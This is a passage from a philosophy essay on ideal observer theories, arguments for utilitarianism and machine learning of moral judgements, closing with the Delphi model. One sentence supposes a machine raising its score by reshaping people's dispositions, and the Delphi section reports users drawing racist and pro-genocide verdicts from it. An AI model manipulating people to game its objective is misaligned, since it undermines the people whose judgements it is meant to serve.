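If "ideal conditions" means conditions in which people judge correctly, the theory reduces to the claim that correct judgements are correct. Firth avoids this by giving his observer knowledge of non-moral facts only. Kawall briefly considers a virtuous observer, but acknowledges that this version would need an independent account of the virtues. The same problem affects his use of moral exemplars, because we need moral judgement to know that Dorothy Day was one.

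Impartiality is harder to define. Ben-Moshe accepts that he assumes a link between morality and impartiality, but he considers the assumption modest. Even slaveholders think that a dispute between two slaveholders calls for an impartial judge. As they learn more about the people they enslave and sympathise with them, he argues, they can come to extend this impartiality to everyone. But a slaveholder could know every non-moral fact and still deny that slaves count. The theory also has to specify whether "everyone" includes animals or people who aren't born yet.

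Even when we agree on who counts, impartiality doesn't determine how to combine their interests. We might call a spectator impartial if she would make the same choice after any two people swapped places. A spectator who adds up happiness and one who protects the worst-off person both pass this test, but the first chooses Policy A and the second chooses Policy B.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a contribution to the same symposium as Lewis's paper, the philosopher Michael Smith describes suitable conditions in terms of reason. For Smith, an act is right if a person would want to do it after reasoning according to valid principles. One such principle might be that it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can, other things being equal. On this account, a psychologist could find out whether people reason by the principle, but not whether it is valid. Smith accepts that if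 no such principles are valid, strictly speaking no act is right, although we might respond by revising our idea of rightness.

### Whether the standard is itself approvable

Sayre-McCord finds a further requirement in Hume and Adam Smith, which is that the standard we use to decide what deserves approval must itself deserve approval. The comparison with colour fails here because a standard for moral judgement can be morally good or bad, whereas our standard for blue has no colour.

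Hume's spectator could fail this test. She praises a statesman for benefiting his own country and ignores the harm to its rivals. She might then notice that judging statesmen this way encourages wars, and disapprove of her own pattern of approval, which would make her standard defective by that same standard.

Adam Smith's spectator approves of any reaction she would share, so she automatically passes a test of whether she approves of her own reactions. Sayre-McCord therefore proposes the harder test of whether she would approve of *our* using her reactions as a standard. Ben-Moshe thinks this is still too easy, because the spectator has no reason to object. But she might have a reason if, for instance, constantly consulting an impartial spectator made people cold towards their friends.

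Ben-Moshe would have our actual selves test the spectator by asking whether we can recognise it as our own best ethical self. This gives uncorrected people a say in choosing the correction. A slaveholder might fail to recognise himself in a spectator who condemns slavery, and Ben-Moshe has to reply that the slaveholder *could* if he used his imagination. Sayre-McCord claims less for the test. If a standard passes, we know it doesn't condemn itself, but we still have no independent reason to accept it.

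### If ideal observers disagree

Firth's definition requires *any* ideal observer to react in the same way. But two observers could know all the facts, have nothing at stake, and still differ in temperament. The benevolent spectator who felt misery 1.2 times as strongly as happiness preferred Policy B, while one who weighs them equally will prefer Policy A, and both seem normal.

If ideal observers split like this, Firth's definition implies that neither policy is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as able to explain how people genuinely disagree. If "B is right" described only the speaker's own feelings, someone who said "B isn't right" wouldn't be contradicting her. On Firth's theory, they make conflicting claims about how the same ideal observers would react. But they can genuinely disagree even if ideal observers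 wouldn't settle the question in favour of either policy.

In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. One response is to accept that moral questions have objective answers only where all ideal observers agree. Ben-Moshe takes a similar view. His universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide everywhere but allows standards such as politeness to differ between countries.

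Another response is to make value relative to groups of people with similar dispositions. Policy B would then be better relative to people who give misery extra weight, and policy A relative to people who don't. That may be harmless for manners, but a government that must choose one policy for both groups would still not know which to choose.

### If people's dispositions changed

Suppose that over several generations, people come to enjoy the sixth person's misery, even when they are well informed, have nothing to gain and can imagine the misery vividly. If value depends on whatever people are disposed to value, the misery would seem to have become good. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply this, but "it comes too close for comfort".

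A similar change in colour vision wouldn't be troubling. Sayre-McCord observes that if we evolved to see ultraviolet light, we might well change our standard for colours. Nobody would think the new standard made something terrible acceptable.

One way to avoid the problem is to tie the standard to the dispositions people have now. Misery would then still be bad in an imagined future where everyone enjoys it, because we would judge that future by our present dispositions. But the people of that future could tie the word "good" to their own dispositions and condemn us as squeamish.

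Michael Smith argues that this kind of repair leaves our attitudes arbitrary. He finds constant grinning annoying, but he would happily lose this dislike if someone gave him a way to do so and a motive. Our disapproval of people who don't care about justice seems different, because we think they are making a mistake. We also disapprove of ourselves in imagined situations where we don't care about justice, but this doesn't make our attitudes less arbitrary, because in some of those situations we would disapprove of our actual selves for caring. Smith concludes that moral disapproval makes sense only if reason requires moral concern.

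Simon Blackburn, whom Smith quotes, thinks philosophers will never find a proof that cruel people are unreasonable. In his view, morality depends on desires we simply have, though we can encourage them in others. Smith answers that even arithmetic depends on dispositions we take for granted, such as the inclination to say 12 when asked for 7 + 5, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary. The comparison shows that a standard can rest on our dispositions without being arbitrary, but it doesn't show that morality is such a standard.

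Using fixed dispositions has a practical advantage when a machine acts on its predictions. If its score depends on how people, as they were before the machine was trained, would react after correction, it can't raise that score by making people love iron atoms. But fixing the dispositions also risks preserving whatever is wrong with them. How serious this risk is depends on how moral progress happens. Slavery could have failed a standard tied to Newton's earlier dispositions if he needed only better information and more sympathy, because correction could have supplied both, but it would still have met that standard if he had to become a different kind of person.

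### Reactions that a thing merits

John McDowell and David Wiggins modify the comparison with colour. Ben-Moshe explains that on views like theirs, value depends on which responses are *warranted*. Danger, for example, depends on whether fear is warranted. A harmless spider may frighten nearly everyone and an odourless poisonous gas may frighten nobody, but only the gas merits fear.

Wiggins answers Socrates differently, because he thinks neither the value nor the reaction comes first. We explain what is funny by mentioning amusement, and we explain when amusement is appropriate by pointing to what is funny in a joke. The explanation is circular, but people can still improve their sense of humour by comparing and discussing jokes. The view also deals easily with changed dispositions, because if everyone came to enjoy the sixth person's misery, their enjoyment would be unmerited.

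The drawback is that "merited" is a normative word. A researcher can record what amuses people and what they think deserves amusement, but under this theory she can't infer from either what actually deserves it.

A feeling is "merited" when it fits its object, but Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out that a fitting feeling can still be wrong to have. A cruel joke may be funny, and so amusement may fit it, even if it would be wrong to laugh while the victim is in the room. Conversely, if a rich man will fund a hospital only if you admire his cruelty, you have an excellent reason to admire it, but that doesn't make it admirable. So only some of the reasons for or against a feeling bear on whether it fits.

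The difference between a fitting reaction and an acceptable one matters when programmers ask people to rate their reactions. If raters report only the amusement they think they ought to feel, the program will learn when laughing is acceptable instead of what is funny. The difference is harder to apply to moral approval, because many of the reasons that bear on whether approval is fitting are themselves moral.

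### Correcting a record of reactions

According to the ideal observer and dispositional theories, a machine that learns from recorded human reactions is learning from reactions people had in the wrong conditions, like someone who studies the colours of buildings from photographs taken at sunset.

A larger sample of spectators reduces random error without correcting for the conditions in which they judge. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a sample of a million has one of about 0.1. But if 60% of people prefer Policy B after reading a short description and 80% would prefer it in ideal conditions, even a sample of a million people who read the description will underestimate the ideal figure by about 20 points.

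A photographer can correct for the light by including a white card in the picture, because she knows how the card looks in daylight. Researchers who want to correct people's moral reactions have no such reference unless they assume the answer to at least one moral question. They can still measure how particular changes in conditions affect those reactions.

| Theory | Correction it requires | What researchers could measure | What they couldn't |
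|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | Give people all the non-moral facts, vividly, and remove personal stakes and attachments | How choices change with more facts or smaller stakes | Reactions to more information than any human can take in |
| Lewis | Have people imagine each option fully, then ask what they want to want | These wishes before and after vivid experience | Who counts as "we" |
| Ben-Moshe | Provide enough facts, remove personal stakes, and encourage sympathy with everyone affected | How choices change after people meet those affected | Who ought to count as affected |
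| Michael Smith | Have people reason according to valid principles | Whether they follow a given principle | Which principles are valid |
| McDowell and Wiggins | Keep only merited reactions | Which reactions people think are merited | Whether they are right |

Suppose researchers randomly divide spectators into two groups. One group reads the usual description, and 60% choose B. The other also spends a day with the sixth person, and 72% choose B. The 12-point difference is a descriptive finding about how acquaintance affects people's choices. On Firth's theory, it doesn't settle what is good, because the 28% who didn't choose B might never change their minds, however much they learned.

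The day with the sixth person may have introduced a new bias. Students in the compassion experiments often felt more for one child than for several, and these spectators met only one of the six people. To check, the researchers could have a third group spend a day with one of the five who gain from Policy A. If only 50% of that group chose B, the researchers would know that people's choices depend partly on whom they meet. They could then introduce a fourth group to all six, but those spectators would have less time with each person and still have to decide how much the sixth person's misery should count against the happiness of the other five.

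## Arguments from utilitarian psychology to utilitarian ethics

Suppose psychological utilitarianism were true after all, and everyone with nothing at stake approved of whatever made people happiest overall. We could then give a simple argument for utilitarianism:

1. Disinterested people approve of whatever produces the most happiness overall.
2. An act is right if disinterested people approve of it.
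3. So an act is right if it produces the most happiness overall.

The claim that approval makes an act right is a bridge premise, and it has all the difficulties of the observer theories. It would also make utilitarianism depend on whether people continue to approve of happiness.

Utilitarians have mostly argued instead from what people desire, how people argue about their duties, or what pleasure feels like. Each of these arguments also needs a normative premise, but some of these premises are much easier to accept than others.

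### Bentham's two masters

Hume used usefulness mainly to explain approval. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English legal reformer, used it to judge laws. He began his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by declaring that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". These determine what we will do, he wrote, and they alone point out what we ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) finds two doctrines in this passage: psychological hedonism, and ethical hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. Read as an argument, the passage might go like this:

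1. Each person acts only to gain pleasure and avoid pain.
2. So pleasure is the only good.
3. So the right act is the one that produces the most happiness for everyone it affects.

Moving from utilitarian psychology to utilitarian ethics requires two normative claims. The first is that pleasure is good, which doesn't follow from the fact that pleasure moves people, because people can be moved by things that aren't good. The second is that everyone's pleasure counts equally. If each person pursues only their own pleasure, the closest ethical theory is egoism, which tells each person to keep doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* treats equal concern for everyone's interests as what separates a utilitarian from an egoist, and nothing in Bentham's psychology implies such concern.

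The psychology even threatens the ethics, because if people can't act against their own pleasure, it seems pointless to tell them that they ought to. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *History of Modern Ethics*, something has to bring each person's happiness into line with everybody's. Bentham relied on rewards and punishments to do this. Suppose a thief would gain 5 units of happiness from a theft and his victim would lose 20. A law that would make the thief lose 6 units as punishment gives him a selfish reason not to steal.

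This explains how a legislator could get selfish people to promote the general happiness, but not why the legislator, who has selfish motives too, ought to try. Bentham later argued for representative democracy partly on the ground that it aligns rulers' interests with those of the people they rule. But democracy is then another way of arranging incentives, and somebody must already want the general happiness to see a reason for it.

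Bentham also came to qualify the psychology. He recognised that "everyone acts from self-interest" is false if it means that everyone acts selfishly, and empty if any motive counts as an interest. He kept it as a generalisation that is safe to assume when designing laws, but accepted that sympathy also moves people. This makes the psychology more believable but weakens the argument from it to utilitarian ethics even further, since one's own pleasure is no longer the only thing that can guide us.

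Bentham wrote that proving the greatest happiness principle was as impossible as it was needless, because whatever we use to prove everything else can't itself be proved. This helps reconcile two of his interpreters. Long (2008), in *Political and Philosophical Radicalism*, writes that Bentham, unlike Hume, readily derived what ought to be from what is. Zhang, in *Jeremy Bentham on David Hume*, reports that Bentham sided with Hume on the difference between is and ought. Both can be right if Bentham derived his recommendations from facts about pleasure together with the greatest happiness principle, which he assumed.

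### Approval as a reason for itself

Bentham rejected the simple argument from approval. Hollander (2016), in *Ethical Utilitarianism and The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, quotes Bentham's attack on people who treat their approval as "a sufficient reason for itself". In a note he expanded in 1819, Bentham named Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume among those who claim to have a moral sense. He complained that such people, when asked why something is right, can only answer that their moral sense tells them so.

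Bentham called this "ipse dixitism", from the Latin for "he himself said it". As Zhang explains, Bentham wanted something outside the feeling of approval to justify and guide it, and he thought only the pleasures and pains an act causes could. In the manuscripts that Long studied, Bentham objects that truth can't rest on "an eternal circle of opinions". He thought people's sensations could provide a foundation because they are matters of fact.

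If the 60 spectators who chose Policy B told Bentham that it just seemed right, he would say they had given no reason. If they mentioned the sixth person's misery, he would accept that as a reason and ask whether they had also counted the happiness of the other five.

The complaint is rather unfair to Hume, whose spectator approves of generosity because it benefits people. Hollander therefore thinks Bentham need not have worried about Hume's moral sense. Bentham himself said that when he read Hume on virtue and utility, he felt as if scales had fallen from his eyes. In *Reading Hume Backwards*, a chapter from his book on classical utilitarianism, Frederick Rosen finds further agreement, for instance that neither writer ranked any kind of pleasure as inherently superior to others.

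Bentham's test is also hard for his own theory to pass, because he can't point to any further consequence to explain why happiness should guide our approval. He tries two answers in the manuscripts. One is that critics who call the principle of utility dangerous are already relying on it, because "dangerous" means likely to do harm. He compares them to Archimedes, who needed another earth to stand on before he could move this one. This answers critics who appeal to bad consequences, but not someone who thinks that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong even when the consequences are good.

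His other answer is that people are "already in most cases disposed to follow" the principle and can give no reason for abandoning it in the rest. But the fact that people usually follow a principle is very close to the kind of support Bentham rejected when others appealed to a moral sense.

John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, wrote in *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833) that nobody can prove that we ought to obey general moral laws or that we ought to follow utility. The most we can say for utility, he argued, is that the pursuit of happiness is natural to us, and Bentham's opponents said the same about reverence for moral laws. Mill found no adequate answer to them in Bentham's work.

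### Mill's proof

Mill tried to give a better answer in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He agreed with Bentham that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary way, but thought he could offer considerations that would persuade a reasonable person:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
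4. So the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts.
6. So the general happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Mill supports his claim about evidence by comparing it to the claim that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "deserving to be desired". A man who longs to see his enemies tortured proves that people can desire torture, but nobody thinks he has proved that torture is desirable.

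Mill's defenders answer that he was offering evidence, not a definition or a deduction. He wrote of the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable, and he had already denied that a strict proof was possible. On this reading, desires are like eyesight, which is sometimes wrong but is still where we have to start to find out what is in front of us. It would be strange to recommend an ultimate end that nobody could want, however well they understood it.

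I find this the more natural reading of Mill

The claim that desires are evidence of what is desirable still leaves a norm in the argument, because it is about how to find out what deserves to be desired. Someone who thinks that human desires are mostly corrupt will reject it, and no survey of desires could change their mind.

The step to the general happiness is harder to defend. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, pointed out that many people's desires for their own happiness don't add up to anybody's desire for the happiness of all. Under Policy A, five people each want their +2 and the sixth wants to escape −6, but none of these desires is for the total of +4.

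Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he had meant only that if each person's happiness is a good, the sum of these goods must be a good. This is more plausible, but it assumes that one person's good can be added to another's. It also doesn't show, without a premise about impartiality, that I have a reason to promote a sum that consists almost entirely of other people's happiness.

The claim that people desire only happiness is descriptive, and there is evidence against it. Caviola and Greene report that people say they value beauty, biodiversity and wisdom for their own sake. They also discuss Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give you a perfectly happy but simulated life. Most people say they would choose real life. But when researchers ask people to imagine that they are already in the machine, and that life outside would be different or worse, most say they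 would stay. So some of people's reluctance to enter the machine may come from a preference for the life they already have.

Mill could answer that a woman who loves wisdom for its own sake desires it as a *part* of her happiness. This protects his claim, but if everything a person wants for its own sake counts as part of her happiness, no experiment could show that she wants something else, and "happiness" no longer names a feeling that we could measure and add up.

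### Sidgwick and unconscious utilitarianism

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick separated utilitarian ethics from the psychology that Bentham and Mill had mixed with it. Book IV distinguishes utilitarianism from the claim that people always seek their own pleasure, and from theories about how moral feelings develop out of experiences of pleasure and pain, all of which a utilitarian can reject.

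Sidgwick nevertheless made careful use of people's moral opinions. He thought common-sense morality was unconsciously utilitarian. Familiar rules, such as keeping promises, are generally useful, and their exceptions tend to come where the rules stop being useful. For example, most people think you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if you have to take an injured stranger to hospital. People also usually start arguing about consequences when two rules conflict or when they disagree about what a rule requires.

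We can set out his argument as follows:

1. Common-sense morality is roughly right.
2. Its rules are too vague, and conflict too often, to guide us without some further principle.
3. The greatest happiness principle explains most of the rules and their exceptions, and settles the conflicts.
4. So we should accept the greatest happiness principle.

The normative premise here is that common-sense morality is roughly right. Sidgwick could fairly assume this because he was addressing people who already believed it. He also relied on a second premise that he thought self-evident on reflection, namely that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He openly treated this premise as normative and didn't claim to derive it from psychology.

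The main difficulty is that utilitarianism doesn't fully match common sense. Most people think it is fine to put their own children first and to give to a favourite charity instead of the most effective one. A utilitarian who has used common sense to support the theory must then use the theory to correct these judgments. This can be legitimate, just as a scientist may trust a theory that explains nearly all her measurements and conclude that the few remaining ones are errors.

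But she should first check whether another theory fits all of them. In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed that we have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, repay kindness and avoid harming people, and that we must use judgement when they conflict. His theory fits ordinary opinion better than Sidgwick's, although it is less simple and doesn't settle conflicts between duties. Choosing between the two theories depends on how much each of these advantages should count, and we can't learn that from a survey of moral opinion.

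Sidgwick accepted that human morality didn't begin as utilitarianism, but he saw utilitarianism as the adult form towards which morality had been developing. Younger people's greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save five doesn't by itself support this view, because a trend can be a change for the worse, and we need a moral standard to judge whether it is.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi, in papers from 1953 and 1955, asked what people would choose if they were impartial. His observer has an equal chance of being any of the *n* people in a society. If *u* with a subscript is the utility of each person's life, her expected utility is:

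W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Under Policy A, she has five chances in six of a life at +2 and one in six of a life at −6, so W is about 0.67. Under Policy B, it is 0.5. She chooses Policy A, as a utilitarian would. The argument has these premises:

1. One policy is morally better than another if someone with an equal chance of being anyone would rationally choose it.
2. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
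3. We can measure different people's utilities on a single scale.
4. So the policy with the highest average utility is morally better.

Assuming that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone amounts to assuming impartiality. A person who thinks that parents have special duties to their own children can fairly ask why the right policy is the one she would choose if she didn't know which children were hers.

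The common scale matters just as much. Suppose we multiply all the sixth person's numbers by 1.5, which doesn't change any choice that person would make. Policy A then gives the sixth person −9 and averages about 0.17 across the group, while Policy B gives the sixth person 0.75 and averages about 0.54, so the observer switches to Policy B. Harsanyi thought we could compare people by imagining having their tastes and circumstances, but we can't use the formula to check whether we have done so correctly.

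Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a deeper objection. In the theory Harsanyi used, utility numbers represent a person's choices between gambles, so they reflect her attitude to risk and may not measure how well off she would be. Even if the original numbers measure well-being, a cautious observer might be so afraid of becoming the sixth person that she gives that life a utility of −8, while leaving the others unchanged. Policy A then scores 0.33, so she chooses Policy B, as she would if she gave the sixth person's life any utility below −7. She is maximising expected utility, as Harsanyi requires, but not total well-being.

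John Broome has tentatively argued that the two measures coincide, so that how much better one life is than another is the same thing as how much that difference counts in rational choices between gambles. If he is right, Harsanyi's conclusion is utilitarian. But Broome's view is a claim about what well-being is, and Harsanyi's mathematics doesn't establish it.

Lara Buchak (2017) questions the theory of rational choice, arguing that a rational person may give the worst outcomes of a gamble more weight than expected utility allows. One version starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. Policy A then scores −6 + 8 × (5/6)², or about −0.44, and Policy B still scores 0.5. If people may choose this way, an impartial observer can rationally protect the worst-off.

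Harsanyi's exercise also changes real people's judgements. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked some participants to consider what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone involved. Those participants were then more likely to favour the greater good in other decisions. To conclude that the exercise improved their judgements, we would have to accept the equal chance as the right test of a moral judgement, which is the premise in dispute.

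### Discrediting the other intuitions

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer (not the Singer whose version of Hume's thesis appeared earlier) use psychology to argue against utilitarianism's rivals. Many people reject utilitarianism because it seems to require pushing the man off the footbridge, which they feel is wrong. If that intuition is unreliable, they have one less reason to reject the theory.

Greene argues against deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. He claims that deontological judgements come mostly from automatic feelings, and that deontological philosophers construct theories to justify those feelings afterwards. Utilitarian judgements, in his view, come from reflection together with a few very general premises, such as that suffering is bad. Caviola and Greene compare moral intuition with people's first answer to a puzzle in which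 a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who do better on such puzzles are more likely to give utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that this doesn't show utilitarianism is the better theory. We can check the puzzle's answer with arithmetic, but have no comparable way to check an answer to the footbridge dilemma.

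Singer (2005) adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could only hurt each other at close range, so our ancestors evolved strong feelings against that kind of violence. Switches that divert trolleys are too recent for us to have evolved feelings about them. Singer thinks it can't matter morally whether someone kills in a way that was already possible a million years ago.

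Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, considers several versions of the argument and finds the following one the strongest. In simplified form:

1. The intuition against pushing responds to how personal the harm is.
2. How personal a harm is doesn't matter morally.
3. So the intuition responds to something that doesn't matter morally.
4. So we should give it no weight.

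Berker objects that experiments support only the claim about what the intuition responds to. The claim that what it responds to doesn't matter morally is a moral judgement, which we have to make by thinking about cases in the ordinary way, and once we have made it, brain scans add nothing to the argument. He also points out that utilitarian judgements might be unreliable too, by failing to respond to something that does matter, such as whether we are using a person as a tool.

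Greene (2014) replied that he never hoped to do without moral premises. Experiments are useful because they reveal what our judgements depend on, which we often can't tell by introspection. He compares this with discovering that juries treat defendants differently according to race. We need a moral premise to call that unjust, but nearly everyone accepts that premise, and the discovery still matters.

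This seems right, and if so, Berker's claim that the science adds nothing is too strong. Someone who refuses to push the man may sincerely believe that she is defending his rights. If she then approves of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, she has to reconsider one of her answers.

But the trapdoor experiment discredits only part of the opposition, since about two in five participants didn't approve even of using the trapdoor. Caviola and Greene note that people also respond to whether a death is a means to saving others or only a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers think this difference matters, and their principle, the doctrine of double effect, is much older than trolley problems. To dismiss it, Greene needs another moral premise, one far more controversial than the claim that using one's hands makes no moral difference.

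He has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the details of the cases. Automatic reactions work well only when evolution, culture or our own experience has trained them for the problem we face. It would take what he calls a cognitive miracle for them to handle new problems well, so we should reason about those more explicitly. This is good advice for problems such as a disagreement over climate policy. But explicit reasoning needs premises, and a deontologist can reason explicitly from the premise that people have rights.

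The evolutionary explanation may also discredit more than Singer wants. Guy Kahane, one of the designers of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, argued in 2011 that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains our dislike of pushing people. If an evolutionary origin discredits the dislike, it should discredit the belief too. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that the principle of equal concern for everyone is an exception. Evolution should have made us favour relatives and allies, so our acceptance of the principle is more likely to come from reason. Even if they are right, this protects only impartiality, and a utilitarian also needs a reason to trust the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad.

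### Sinhababu and the reliability of introspection

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, offers such a reason. He accepts sceptical arguments against nearly all our moral beliefs and tries to rescue one. His first argument has three premises:

1. The reliability of a process is the probability that the beliefs it generates are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection reliably generates the belief that pleasure is good.
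3. No other process is independently reliable in generating moral beliefs.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Phenomenal introspection means attending to what an experience is like. It differs from moral approval, which Sinhababu doesn't trust. A process's reliability is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true, and Sinhababu judges introspection by its non-moral results to avoid assuming any moral beliefs. When I attend to hearing a sound, I learn that the experience has a volume, and I'm rarely wrong about such things. He thinks I can also learn by introspection that pleasure is good. Similarly, people had a reason to trust Galileo's telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it had proved reliable for distant objects on earth.

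Sinhababu cites disagreement as evidence against other sources of moral belief. Many societies have considered genocide permissible and many haven't, so whatever process produced most of these beliefs must often be wrong. By the same reasoning, if one process produced all the hundred spectators' verdicts and only one policy is better, that process was right at most 60% of the time.

The argument becomes normative when it claims that introspection shows pleasure to be *good*. A critic can agree that we learn through introspection that pleasure is pleasant, and even that we like it, but deny that we learn anything about moral value this way. Galileo's telescope revealed the same kinds of properties on Jupiter as on earth, such as shape and position. But the goodness of a pleasure is a different kind of property from the loudness of a sound, so introspection's past success with loudness is weaker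 evidence that it is reliable about goodness.

A critic could also use the same method to defend sympathy. Some people are good at imagining what others feel, which we can check by asking those others. If success with non-moral beliefs carries over to moral ones, we should also trust these people's sympathetic judgement that the sixth person's misery is unfair. Sinhababu allows that another reliable process might exist, but asks for evidence of it. He could add that sympathetic people disagree with each other, but people disagree about the value of pleasure too. Some ascetics have thought it worthless, and many people think a torturer's enjoyment is bad in itself.

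His second argument starts from the idea that something is good if it *should* please every possible being with moral feelings. He holds that a feeling should occur when it is accurate, and argues that pleasure can be accurate for everyone only if it resembles what it represents, as a quotation resembles the words it quotes. He concludes that pleasure is goodness, because only pleasure resembles pleasure.

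The argument depends on a normative judgment about what makes a feeling accurate. Fear seems accurate when it is a response to danger, even though a danger such as poisonous gas doesn't resemble fear. If fear can fit its object without resembling it, perhaps pleasure can too, and then delight at a fair decision might be accurate because the decision is fair. Sinhababu would answer that only resemblance gives the same result for all possible beings. This supports his account only if we already think morality has to be universal in this very strong sense.

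Even if pleasure is the only good, utilitarianism doesn't follow immediately. Introspection on my own pleasure may give me reason to think that yours is good, but it can't show that five people's pleasure outweighs a sixth person's misery. A hedonist could consistently believe that nobody may make one person miserable to please others.

### Rawlette on the feeling of goodness

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette makes a stronger claim about pleasure. In her view, we don't infer that it is good from what it feels like, because feeling good in this way is what "intrinsically good" *means*. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that he can describe only as "good" and "bad". If his description is accurate, it is descriptive and normative at once, and there is no gap to cross:

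1. Pleasure has a felt quality of goodness.
2. To be intrinsically good is to have that quality.
3. So pleasure is intrinsically good.

Moore would say that "Is pleasure good?" is an open question. Rawlette answers that it seems open because "good" has several senses. A pleasure can have bad effects, or be a sign of a cruel character. But if someone said that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would wonder whether they were talking about pleasure at all. Rawlette accepts that even a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, although the disposition that produces it is terrible for everyone else.

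Some philosophers deny that pain has any built-in badness. Sharon Street, for example, thinks it is bad because of our attitude towards it. Both sides can appeal to people who, after taking morphine or having certain brain operations, still feel the sensation of pain but don't mind it. Street can say that these people have lost their aversion to the sensation, and Rawlette can say that they have lost a further feeling of badness. Rawlette argues that the badness can't just be avoiding something or planning to avoid it, because people sometimes pull away reflexively without feeling pain, and newborn babies feel pain without being able to plan.

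Rawlette also describes how Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients often carried on. When Brand's team tried a system that caused pain elsewhere in the body, patients switched it off. This is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that a warning alone doesn't. But Street can accept that, since she thinks aversion is part of what pain is.

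The second premise introduces the norm. If "intrinsically good" just means having a certain felt quality, it is easy to show that pleasure is intrinsically good, but we can still ask why anyone ought to promote that quality in other people. Rawlette replies that pain doesn't seem bad only for the sufferer. It seems to warrant help from anyone who can give it, and the feeling contains no reference to a particular person who must act. But the absence of such a reference doesn't show that everyone has to respond, since it leaves open who, if anyone, does.

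She also argues that there is no deep, separate self that would make my future pain my concern alone. If a person is only a series of connected experiences, my reason to prevent my own pain next year may be similar to my reason to prevent yours. This is probably her best argument for impartiality, though an egoist could accept the same account of the self and conclude that he has less reason to care about his own future. People who agree that everyone's pain matters equally may still disagree about Policy A, because the sixth person's misery feels just as bad when five other people are happy.

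## Adding moral standards to systems that learn from people

Like the arguments for utilitarianism, any decision to act on a machine's predictions needs a normative premise that somebody has to supply. Researchers on one well-known project tried to keep their own moral opinions out of it as far as possible.

### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that gives short verdicts on everyday situations. It outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

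The Allen Institute for AI opened a public demonstration of Delphi in October 2021. The latest version of the study is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the model on 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets, a collection they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most of the people who made these judgements were educated white Americans doing paid online tasks.

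On 1,000 test examples from outside the training data, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time. Those of GPT-4, a more general model without this training, matched 79.5% of the time. Some of Delphi's advantage probably comes from being trained on this particular crowd's answers, since the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given a few examples.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

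Jiang and colleagues measured one kind of bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with about 6% of those about wealth or class. When they changed the wording to "poor people *should* have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore reflect how the world treats poor people rather than what the crowd thought was right.

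The researchers counted every disagreement as an error because they assumed that every group should have every right. The assumption is reasonable, but they took it from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not from the crowd.

### Whether Delphi only describes

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's moral judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. Talat, Blix and colleagues had already rejected this defence of Delphi's 2021 version in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that a moral judgement ranks some states of the world above others, so a system that produces such judgements is normative whatever its makers intend.

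A system can predict people's moral judgements without making any of its own. Delphi's output "it's rude" looks like a verdict, but its makers could change the wording to "about 70 of 100 American crowdworkers would call this rude", which would only be a forecast.

Rewording Delphi's output wouldn't help when another system acts on it. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers have used it to steer artificial players away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In both cases, the engineers added the bridge premise that a machine should do what the crowd approves of. Talat and colleagues are right that this is a normative decision, and calling Delphi descriptive doesn't justify it.

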